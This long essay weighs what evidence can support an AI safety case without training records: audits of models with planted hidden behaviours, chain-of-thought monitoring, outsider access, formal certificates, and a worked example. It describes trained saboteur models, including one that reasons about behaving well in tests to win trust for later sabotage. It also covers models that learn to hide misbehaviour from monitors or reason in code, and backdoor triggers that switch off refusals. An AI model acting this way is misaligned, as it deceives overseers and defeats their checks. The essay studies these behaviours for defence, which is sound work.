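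The two tools that were key to winning were a set of interpretability tools, which need only the weights, and a search engine for the model's training data. An auditor who knows nothing about the model's history can't use the search engine, and so loses a direct route to the explanation. Anyone could still confirm a suspected objective by testing the model, but an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the auditor didn't have the training data.

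Sheshadri and colleagues made the question measurable by building 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team planted the behaviours by training the models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

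An AI agent then questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. The agent counted as successful if any guess was right. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in training method.

The value of white-box tools also depended on the training.

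| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training not to confess | Effect of white-box tools on the agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none; about 34% either way |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

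A reviewer who doesn't know how a model was built can't tell which row applies. This matters when an audit finds nothing, because that result is weaker evidence if the auditors would have found the fault a fifth of the time rather than half the time. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the network. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which ones future frontier models will resemble.

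White-box tools sometimes helped a great deal. One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. But with either of two black-box tools, which sent the model many varied prompts, the agent found it in 15. One white-box tool, which altered activations to make the models more honest, did harm because the models then often confessed to faults they did not have.

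The best tools overall were black-box. One of them gave the model the openings of many varied texts to complete, outside the usual chat format. This raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58%. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, whose completions resembled the training material. The gain largely disappeared on the hardest models.

An audit that looks only at a model's behavior can succeed if the model is not hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, read a selection and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs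 within two hours. The agent's reports and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs, because the worst conversations were obscured by the many others.

Nobody had trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, which Treutlein and colleagues call the main limitation. A developer who cites the result in a safety case also has to claim that nothing in the real model's training taught it to hide what it is doing.

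### Reading a model's written reasoning

In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur checked whether the employee had the authority to do this, found that they didn't, and refused. It behaved well, but in its written reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing in a test might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later.

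Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without the weights or training records. Incriminating reasoning is good evidence if the model's actions confirm it, whatever the model's history. Innocent reasoning supports a claim of good conduct only if the model would have written down a bad plan if it had one.

That depends on training, and researchers have found several ways to break the connection. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) surveys them:

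- Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised bad reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the model went on cheating while its reasoning looked harmless.
- McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular strings of text, and the model learned to reason in a code.
- Haskins and colleagues (2026) only trained models on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the reasoning.

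OpenAI's proposal to keep automated graders away from the reasoning addresses the first two cases but not the third, in which no grader penalised the reasoning. A developer who wants to rely on clean reasoning therefore has to know what documents the model read as well as what its training rewarded. This would be hard to establish, because descriptions of monitors are easy to find on the internet.

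A developer who never trains against a model's reasoning directly can still end up doing much the same thing. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a developer who notices alarming reasoning during training and adds examples of nicer reasoning to correct it. Doing this once is reasonable, but Apollo argues that after enough such corrections, the process is hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning itself. A reviewer who asks only whether any grader saw the reasoning would miss this, because the developer could truthfully answer no.

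The written steps can also be unreliable when models are under no pressure to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* examined models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with no monitor involved, and found that correct answers often came with invalid steps, more so on harder problems. If the steps don't explain how a model reached a correct answer, a reviewer should be careful about treating them as a record of its intentions.

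Written reasoning can still provide evidence when evaluators don't know how a model was trained. One method is to edit the reasoning and see whether the model's behavior changes. In a joint project with OpenAI on its o3 model, Apollo Research removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages into reasoning that lacked them lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results show that o3's written reasoning affected its behavior, however the model was trained, but not that the reasoning included everything that affected its behavior.

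Another way is to focus on tasks that the model can't do without writing. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on how much computation a model can do without writing, and Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. The limit comes from the architecture, which a reviewer with the weights can see.

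If a cyberattack takes a chain of reasoning far longer than the limit, the model has to write some of the plan down, however it was trained. But it could write in code, as McCarthy and colleagues' model did, so the reviewer also needs evidence that the text means what it appears to mean. The limit doesn't help with decisions that take little reasoning, such as whether to give a wrong answer on purpose.

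### Whether outsiders should get deeper access

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research argues that reading a model's written reasoning is no longer enough. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time. Methods that read its activations found signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. A newer method, which translates activations into ordinary language, found signs 16% of the time when the model had written nothing about it.

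Like any probe's results, these percentages may include false positives. If the method behind the 6.5% wrongly flagged 5% of conversations, most of its flags would be false alarms. Nobody knows in which conversations the model really was aware, so the gap between 0.8% and 6.5% is a reason to look further, not a measurement of hidden awareness.

The better argument for access comes from experiments that change the model. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. A reviewer who sees new bad behaviour after doing this has learned something that black-box tests missed, and doesn't need the training history to interpret it. If the behaviour doesn't change, the reviewer may have suppressed the wrong activations.

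Apollo asks companies to give outside evaluators at least the raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the activations. It also says that a company that suppresses test awareness in its own tests should let outsiders do the same. Apollo would benefit from this access because it tests models for all the frontier companies, but its request for equal treatment is still reasonable, because without it a company could publish a result that no outsider could check.

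Apollo also says that activations are harder to suppress through training than a model's visible answers. That may well be true of models whose developers never trained them against detectors, but for a model with no records, the claim relies on the same premise as the blue team's probes.

The security objections are serious. An evaluator with fine-tuning access and details of the safety classifiers would learn how to get around them, and a leak would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues add several further risks:

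- An evaluator can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gives to each token.
- A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack.
- An evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.
- Supervising outsiders takes up the time of staff whom the company needs elsewhere.

Most of the proposed protections come from other industries. Evaluators can use an interface that runs their analysis without giving them the weights, use temporary accounts that log what they do, or work in a secure room, which Apollo Research suggested in 2024. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks. They are less optimistic about cryptographic tools that would let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing it, because these are still too slow for very large computations.

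Some companies prefer to let outsiders review their methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company ran large worst-case experiments and asked outside assessors to examine its methods and evidence. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major laboratories could run such experiments. The assessors pointed out gaps that mattered for the decision. But a reviewer who checks the reasoning behind a result still has to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

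Deeper access to the finished model would still leave some doubts, as Apollo explains in its July proposal. A scheming model can escape detection at the end of training if it chooses well when to scheme and nobody can follow its reasoning. A version saved partway through training might still have schemed openly. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, but argues that even a plausible chance justifies examining the training run. A reviewer who has only the final weights can't use this evidence, because it is about how the model was trained.

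A model's training history is in some ways harder to share safely than its activations. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. But a training method may fit in a sentence, and once an evaluator has heard it, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two saved versions whose behaviour differs markedly.

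It also suggests something less sensitive, a log of each time the developer saw a problem during training and what it did in response. The log would be direct evidence of whether the developer had repeatedly cleaned up the model's reasoning. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much cleaning up is too much.

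## Formal certificates that anyone can check

A reviewer who inspects a model's activations and finds nothing still has to argue that the tools would have found a fault. A formal proof avoids this problem because it applies to every case its statement covers, including cases nobody thought to test. A certificate is a proof written in enough detail for a simple program, the checker, to verify every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so a certificate that passes is equally good evidence even if its producer is hostile. This makes certificates the clearest case of process-independent evidence.

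### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. The common solution was a digital signature showing that the program came from a trusted company. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula objected that trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. He wanted evidence about the program itself rather than about where it came from.

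The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program on that computer sends a proof that the program obeys the policy. The computer derives from the program what the proof has to establish, and runs the program only if the proof establishes it.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives an example. An operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user, made up of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. Users may install small programs that work on their own entries, and the system gives each program the address of its user's entry, r0. A program may read both words, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not access any other memory.

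Suppose a user writes a program that adds 1 to the data word whenever the tag allows it. The system works backwards through the program and calculates what must be true before each step for the remaining steps to be safe.

| Step | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| 1. Load the tag from r0 | r0 is readable, and if the tag is not zero, r0 + 8 is readable and writable |
| 2. If the tag is zero, go to step 6 | If the tag is not zero, r0 + 8 is readable and writable |
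| 3. Load the data word from r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable and writable |
| 4. Add 1 to it | r0 + 8 is writable |
| 5. Store the result at r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is writable |
| 6. Return | Nothing |

The user has to prove that the condition in the first row follows from what the system guarantees. Writing rd for "readable" and wr for "writable", the guarantee is

rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8))

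and the condition to prove is

rd(r0) and (if tag ≠ 0, then rd(r0 + 8) and wr(r0 + 8))

Each part of the condition appears in the guarantee, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the user leaves out step 2, the program always writes to the data word, and the condition becomes that r0 + 8 is writable whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the guarantee, so no valid proof exists. If someone later alters the program, the system calculates a new condition, and the old proof passes only if the altered program is also safe.

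Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks. Producing the proofs was harder, because a program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and someone has to find it. Necula doubted that proving programs safe in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped that compilers would one day generate the proofs.

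### What a reviewer still has to trust

Certificates remove the need to trust the producer, but the reviewer still relies on several other things:

- **The checker.** Necula estimates that a simple version takes only a couple of pages of code, so several people can read it, or write their own and compare.
- **The rules of logic.** A false rule could let someone prove a false statement. Necula admits to having chosen the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.
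- **The specification.** This is the exact statement that the certificate proves. Necula's theorem for the safety policy is that a program reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, finishes in a permitted state. A program that runs forever can satisfy it.
- **The hardware.** Necula and Lee prove safety for a simplified processor without a cache, pipeline or timing. In 2018, researchers showed with an attack called Spectre that real processors can leak the contents of memory through timing, even when a program never officially reads that memory.

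The reviewer also has to check that the program in use is the one the certificate covers. None of this requires knowing how the producer worked. But if the producer also wrote the specification, the reviewer has to read it with suspicion, because the checker would accept a valid proof of a useless statement.

A developer could seek certificates for a model's outputs, for the software around the model, or for the model's own behaviour.

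### Certificates for what a model produces

Mathematics is the best current example of certified outputs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who wants to know only whether the theorems are true can run the checker and read the formal statements.

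OpenAI's much larger release on 6 October was only partly formalized. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model.

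Published figures for the share of results that Lean has checked look inconsistent. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gave about 42% of the main results. The second figure may count families, which can contain several manuscripts, since 162 is about 44% of the 372 families. On either count, more than half of the results had no certificate.

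Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

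Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without Lean versions. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the proofs had Lean versions, though it may have repeated an old count.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results. That caution is unnecessary for a Lean proof of a theorem, because anyone can check it today.

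### When the certificate and the paper differ

A certificate covers the formal statement, which may differ from the text that people read. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, so the certificate was sound even though the written proof was wrong.

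Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether solutions to these equations always stay well behaved is a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and OpenAI announced in September that they do not. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five, which is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

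They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because ordinary language is ambiguous. This is a worst-case theorem, and a text's author can settle many ambiguities by answering a question. So the word "verified" on a document applies only to the formal statement. If an AI system wrote both the code for a safety interlock and the manual that describes it, a proof about the code would give a reviewer no assurance about the manual.

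On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, which show the difference between certificates and expert opinion. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain puzzles. OpenAI published the argument and its Lean version at the request of the three specialists who will check it, Inc. Russia reported. Another was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theories exist in a strict mathematical sense. OpenAI has withheld that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders must rely on its word and, later, the committee's.

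Certificates for code work like certificates for mathematics. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a reviewer doesn't need to know which model wrote it or whether that model had aims of its own. That would help a company whose staff can't review all the code that its AI writes. But the specification has to be right. If an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The engineer also has to specify that the output contains the same names as the input, and for most useful programs the list of requirements is much longer.

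AI systems may change the economics that worried Necula. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If machines can write long proofs cheaply, people will mostly have to read specifications. The machine writing the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, provided it can't exploit a bug in the checker and somebody else decides what it has to prove. Bastounis and colleagues add a practical condition for Lean, that the proof must not use extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a step unproved.

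### Certificates for the software around a model

A sandbox or a permission system is ordinary software, so engineers can apply the methods of proof-carrying code to it directly. The best-known certified system of this kind is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, describes a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for each line of code. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct.

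The certificate is useful in a safety case because it covers every program that could run inside the sandbox. Suppose a developer proves that no program in the sandbox can open a network connection except to one named server. The proof holds even if the model inside is deceptive or carries a planted trigger, so the developer can use it in a control argument without a premise about how the model was built. A red team that attacked the same sandbox for a month and failed would provide much weaker evidence.

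The certificate doesn't cover how the model uses the permitted connection. If the named server forwards messages, the model can send instructions to the outside world without breaking any rule in the specification. If people read the model's answers, the model may persuade one of them to carry a file out. Developers can prove that a permission system enforces its rules, but they still have to judge which rules will keep people safe.

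### Certificates for a neural network

A certificate for the model itself would be the most useful, because it could support the claim that a capable model won't behave badly. Researchers can already prove facts about neural networks, usually that an output stays within certain limits for every input in some range.

The simplest method tracks ranges through the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

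y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

The first term lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two terms rise together and y is always 1. To prove that y is at least 0.5, the tool can split the range of x in half and repeat the calculation on each half, which gives a y between 0.5 and 1.5 both times.

Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because halving the range of each input gives two pieces for one input but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Modern tools calculate tighter ranges and split only where it helps, but the computation required can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

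Small networks with few inputs can be formally verified. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made of 45 networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each. One property it tested was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. People can state this safety property exactly because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed.

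For images, the usual property is robustness, meaning that no small change to a picture alters the network's answer. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They could prove for only about 35% of the test pictures (a certified error of about 65%) that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 3% of the brightness range. An annual competition for verification tools has since included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only for very small changes to the pictures.

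Shi and colleagues trained their networks to be easier to verify. This training helped them find the proofs, but a reviewer without the training records could still run the verification on the finished weights and get the same result. The proof would also cover backdoor triggers that no tester could find, as long as they changed the picture by an amount within the certified range. It would not cover backdoors that need a larger change, or pictures for which there is no proof.

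The reviewer needs to check how the tool handles rounding, because many verification tools reason about exact numbers while computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this mismatch to find inputs that broke a network's "verified" robustness.

Language models are much further from certification. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. If a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy. A compact proof avoids most of those runs by using an understanding of how the network works.

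Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that each part of the network departs slightly from the neat mechanism, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors.

A chatbot can't be tested on every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof would therefore have to be compact, and the methods that work on a toy transformer have yet to produce a useful guarantee for a model of commercial size. Even with better methods, somebody would still have to define the property to prove, and nobody has a formula that identifies which answers would help someone build a weapon.

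### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think developers should aim for mathematical guarantees of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model.

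In an example with invented numbers, an AI system proposes insulin doses for a diabetic patient and a pump delivers them. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 70. The world model is that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50. If blood sugar is 180, the pump can allow a dose of up to (180 − 70) / 50 = 2.2 units. Engineers could prove that the pump blocks any larger dose, whatever the AI proposes, so nobody would need to know how the AI was trained.

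If the patient has been exercising and each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 60, a dose of 2.2 units lowers it to 48. The proof is correct, but the patient may collapse because the world model was wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs apply to symbols, but people want guarantees about the physical world. Dickson doubts that anyone will have models and measurements accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the harms that worry people most. For example, a guarantee that the chatbot won't meaningfully help an amateur grow a virus would need a specification that defines "meaningful help" and a world model that predicts what amateurs do with advice and how their cultures respond. Errors in either would weaken the guarantee, and no checker could find them.

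The objection seems right about broad guarantees, such as a proof that a general-purpose assistant will never contribute to a catastrophe, but it is much weaker against narrow ones. Necula's policy specifies only which memory a program may touch, yet a valid certificate rules out a class of attacks, whoever wrote the program. A laboratory could likewise require a proof that its DNA-printing machine never prints a sequence without a signed approval. Biologists would still have to judge which sequences to approve, and might judge wrongly, but an AI system that controlled the machine could no longer bypass them through the machine's software.

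Engineers can also make a narrow specification more cautious where the world model is doubtful. If they assume that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by up to 100, the pump allows only 1.1 units at a reading of 180. This limit protects a patient who is twice as sensitive as expected, but it gives most patients less insulin than they need. The proof is equally valid for this limit and a less cautious one, so engineers have to use medical evidence to choose between them.

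## How much of a full safety case this evidence can support

Suppose an AI developer goes bankrupt and a software company buys its last model at auction. The buyer receives only the weights and the program that runs them. The liquidators have wiped the training data and the logs, the former staff won't talk, and the buyer can't find out how much of the development work AI agents did. The buyer wants to run the model for a year as an assistant for office workers, where it would answer questions and use email, a browser and a code editor.

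The model's capability mostly determines what the buyer can put in a safety case. The disk might hold a model far below any dangerous ability, or one comparable to the strongest of 2026, such as GPT-6 Cyber. The test results and probabilities given here for both models are invented.

### The claim and its parts

Following Clymer and colleagues, the buyer justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves can't reach the weights and that business customers will follow the terms of service. The buyer can do this without knowing how the model was built, because these assumptions concern its own servers, contracts and customers.

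The top claim, with the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, is that the system has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the year. The buyer splits it into three parts:

- **Misuse:** nobody can use the model to cause a catastrophe.
- **Autonomous harm:** the model won't cause a catastrophe by acting on its own.
- **Future change:** both claims stay true all year, while customers, attackers and the software around the model change.

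The split adds the premise that every catastrophe falls under one of these headings. A catastrophe caused by thousands of firms acting on the same honest but wrong advice might not. A reviewer can look for such gaps without training records.

### If the model is weak

The disk holds a model with one billion weights. After delivery, virologists write 200 new laboratory problems, and testers fine-tune the model on expert answers to other problems. The model then solves 3 of the 200 new problems and 30 of 200 much easier ones. It completes none of 100 practice hacking tasks and 4 of 100 beginners' tasks. It loses track of any job after about a dozen steps.

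The main remaining doubt about misuse is that somebody locked a strong model to look weak, and that the lock survived the fine-tuning. The model's size helps here, because anyone can count the weights on the disk. If many companies have released models of that size, trained in different ways, and none comes near a dangerous ability, then a strong model on this disk would require a training method far better than any known. This premise is about what any developer could achieve, so the buyer doesn't need to know what this developer did. Small models improve from year to year, which is a reason to want the wide margin seen on the easier tasks. A large file isn't evidence of a strong model, though, because it can hold a weak one, like the padded model in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

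The same results cover most autonomous harm, since a model that loses track of its task after a dozen steps can't run a secret campaign. The model could still have a planted trigger. Someone who knows the right phrase might get it to put a false account number on an invoice, which would be fraud but not a catastrophe. If the buyer connected the same model to the valves of a chemical plant, a trigger could kill people without the model needing any skill. The safety case therefore covers only office work.

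To address future changes, the buyer can keep the weights fixed and compare them regularly with a stored copy, repeat the tests every few months with the latest tools, and require a new review before customers connect the model to anything else. The buyer makes all these arrangements itself, so it knows their history.

Nearly the whole safety case for the weak model can be made without knowing how it was developed. It still depends on the assumptions that the list of threats is complete, that the tasks are good proxies for real harm, and that no unknown method can make a small model highly capable.

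### If the model is strong

Suppose instead that the model solves most of the new hacking tasks. The buyer can no longer argue that the model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, and obtaining the missing records of how it was built wouldn't change that.

The misuse part of the buyer's safety case has to rely on safeguards. The buyer can check customers' identities, screen questions and answers with classifiers, lock accounts after suspicious requests and pay a red team to attack the whole system. The buyer chose these measures and knows where they came from. A reviewer can also judge whether the red team is as good as real attackers without seeing the model's training records.

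The buyer can't show that nobody planted a trigger in the model and kept the key. A criminal with the key could switch off the model's refusals. The buyer's own classifier would still block a plainly worded answer, provided the classifier came from a different source and the key didn't work on it too. But the trigger might also make the model answer in code, so that an attack plan looks like a recipe. The buyer could have another model reword every answer. This should destroy many codes, but it would often spoil computer programs and exact figures.

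A safety case against autonomous harm is harder to support. The buyer can test the model's conduct, probe its activations and read its written reasoning, but clean results support the claim only if the model isn't hiding its behaviour. Realistic tests reduce this doubt, but without a history of how the model was built, the buyer can't rule out that someone trained it against these methods. Even a complete history wouldn't remove every doubt that Barnett and Thiergart raise about a model that might act on its own.

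Future changes are hard to cover because the strong model has no deployment record on the day it arrives. The buyer can release it in stages, but each new tool creates a setting that the earlier stages didn't cover. If the buyer finds a fault and retrains the model, the buyer will know what the retraining involved but still not how the original model was built, and will have to run most of the tests again.

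| Part of the claim | Best evidence without the history | Premises left for the weak model | Premises left for the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Failure on new problems after fine-tuning; safeguards that a red team has attacked | The tasks are good stand-ins; no unknown method makes small models strong | The red team matches the attackers; nobody holds a key to a planted trigger |
| Autonomous harm | Failure on long tasks; limits on what the model can reach | The same as for misuse | The model doesn't hide its behaviour; testers have thought of every route to harm |
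| Future change | Fixed weights, repeated tests, monitoring and staged release | Better tools won't close the wide margin | Good conduct in one setting carries over to the next |

### The cost of one missing premise

The buyer of the strong model could put a probability on each main premise of its safety case and compare the result with what it could claim if it had reliable development records.

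| Premise | With process knowledge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of threats is complete | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The red team is as good as the attackers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The safeguards and the use stay as reviewed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The model does not hide its behaviour | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| All four are true | 0.77 | 0.49 |

If the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is their product:

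0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49

Without the history, a claim that was probably true becomes about as likely to be unsupported as supported. More red-teaming won't make up the loss, because the buyer's confidence in the claim could not exceed 0.6 even if it became certain of the other three premises. The 0.49 figure is also slightly too high, because a red team without the training records has less idea where to look.

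*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this multiplication to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that a developer could notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its three main parts were that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five more, and they would switch the model off within another. With the supporting assumptions, there were seven probabilities to multiply, and illustrative values, including 0.6 for the monitoring, gave a confidence of about 0.2. To reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

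Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. This gives a lower bound that holds however the premises are related. In the buyer's case, the bound is 0.75 with process knowledge and 0.40 without it. In their own example, the doubts added up to more than 1, so the lower bound was zero.

They warn against taking such figures literally. Every added premise lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one that leaves its assumptions out. Premises can also be related, as when the same small team is responsible for both the monitoring and the shutdown. Their method comes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*,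 expect expert judgement to remain part of such claims, because certainty about them is rarely possible. The 0.6 in the buyer's case is a judgement of this kind, and a more suspicious reviewer might choose 0.3. The calculation is most useful for showing which premise matters most.

A model with an unsound safety case may still do no harm, so a confidence of 0.49 doesn't mean a 51% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1% if any premise is false and negligible otherwise. The risk is then about 0.5% without process knowledge (0.51 × 1%) and 0.23% with it. Process knowledge would cut the risk by more than half, but to meet the 0.1% threshold, the buyer would still have to bring the chance of a false premise below 10%.

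The weak model does much better. The margin is so wide that small differences in skill between the red team and the attackers hardly matter, so the premise about their skill might have a probability of 0.99. The premise that the model isn't hiding great ability might have a probability of 0.99 with process knowledge and 0.98 without. The product is about 0.88 either way. Even if a premise were false, the model probably couldn't do much. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were 0.1%, the overall risk would be about 0.012%. That meets the 0.1% threshold, but it is more than a thousand times the yearly limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use in their illustration.

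### Restricting what the model can reach

A control argument assumes that the model and some of its users intend harm, so the buyer can drop the weakest premise. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which reports the views of people who build and assure such systems, quotes one practitioner's advice to "box it in and prove it".

Suppose the buyer gives up on the office assistant and instead uses the strong model to sort an airline's maintenance reports into 20 categories. The model runs on a computer with no network connection, and a simple program passes on only a category number. Nobody can get an attack plan out of this system by asking for one, whatever the model can do and whoever trained it.

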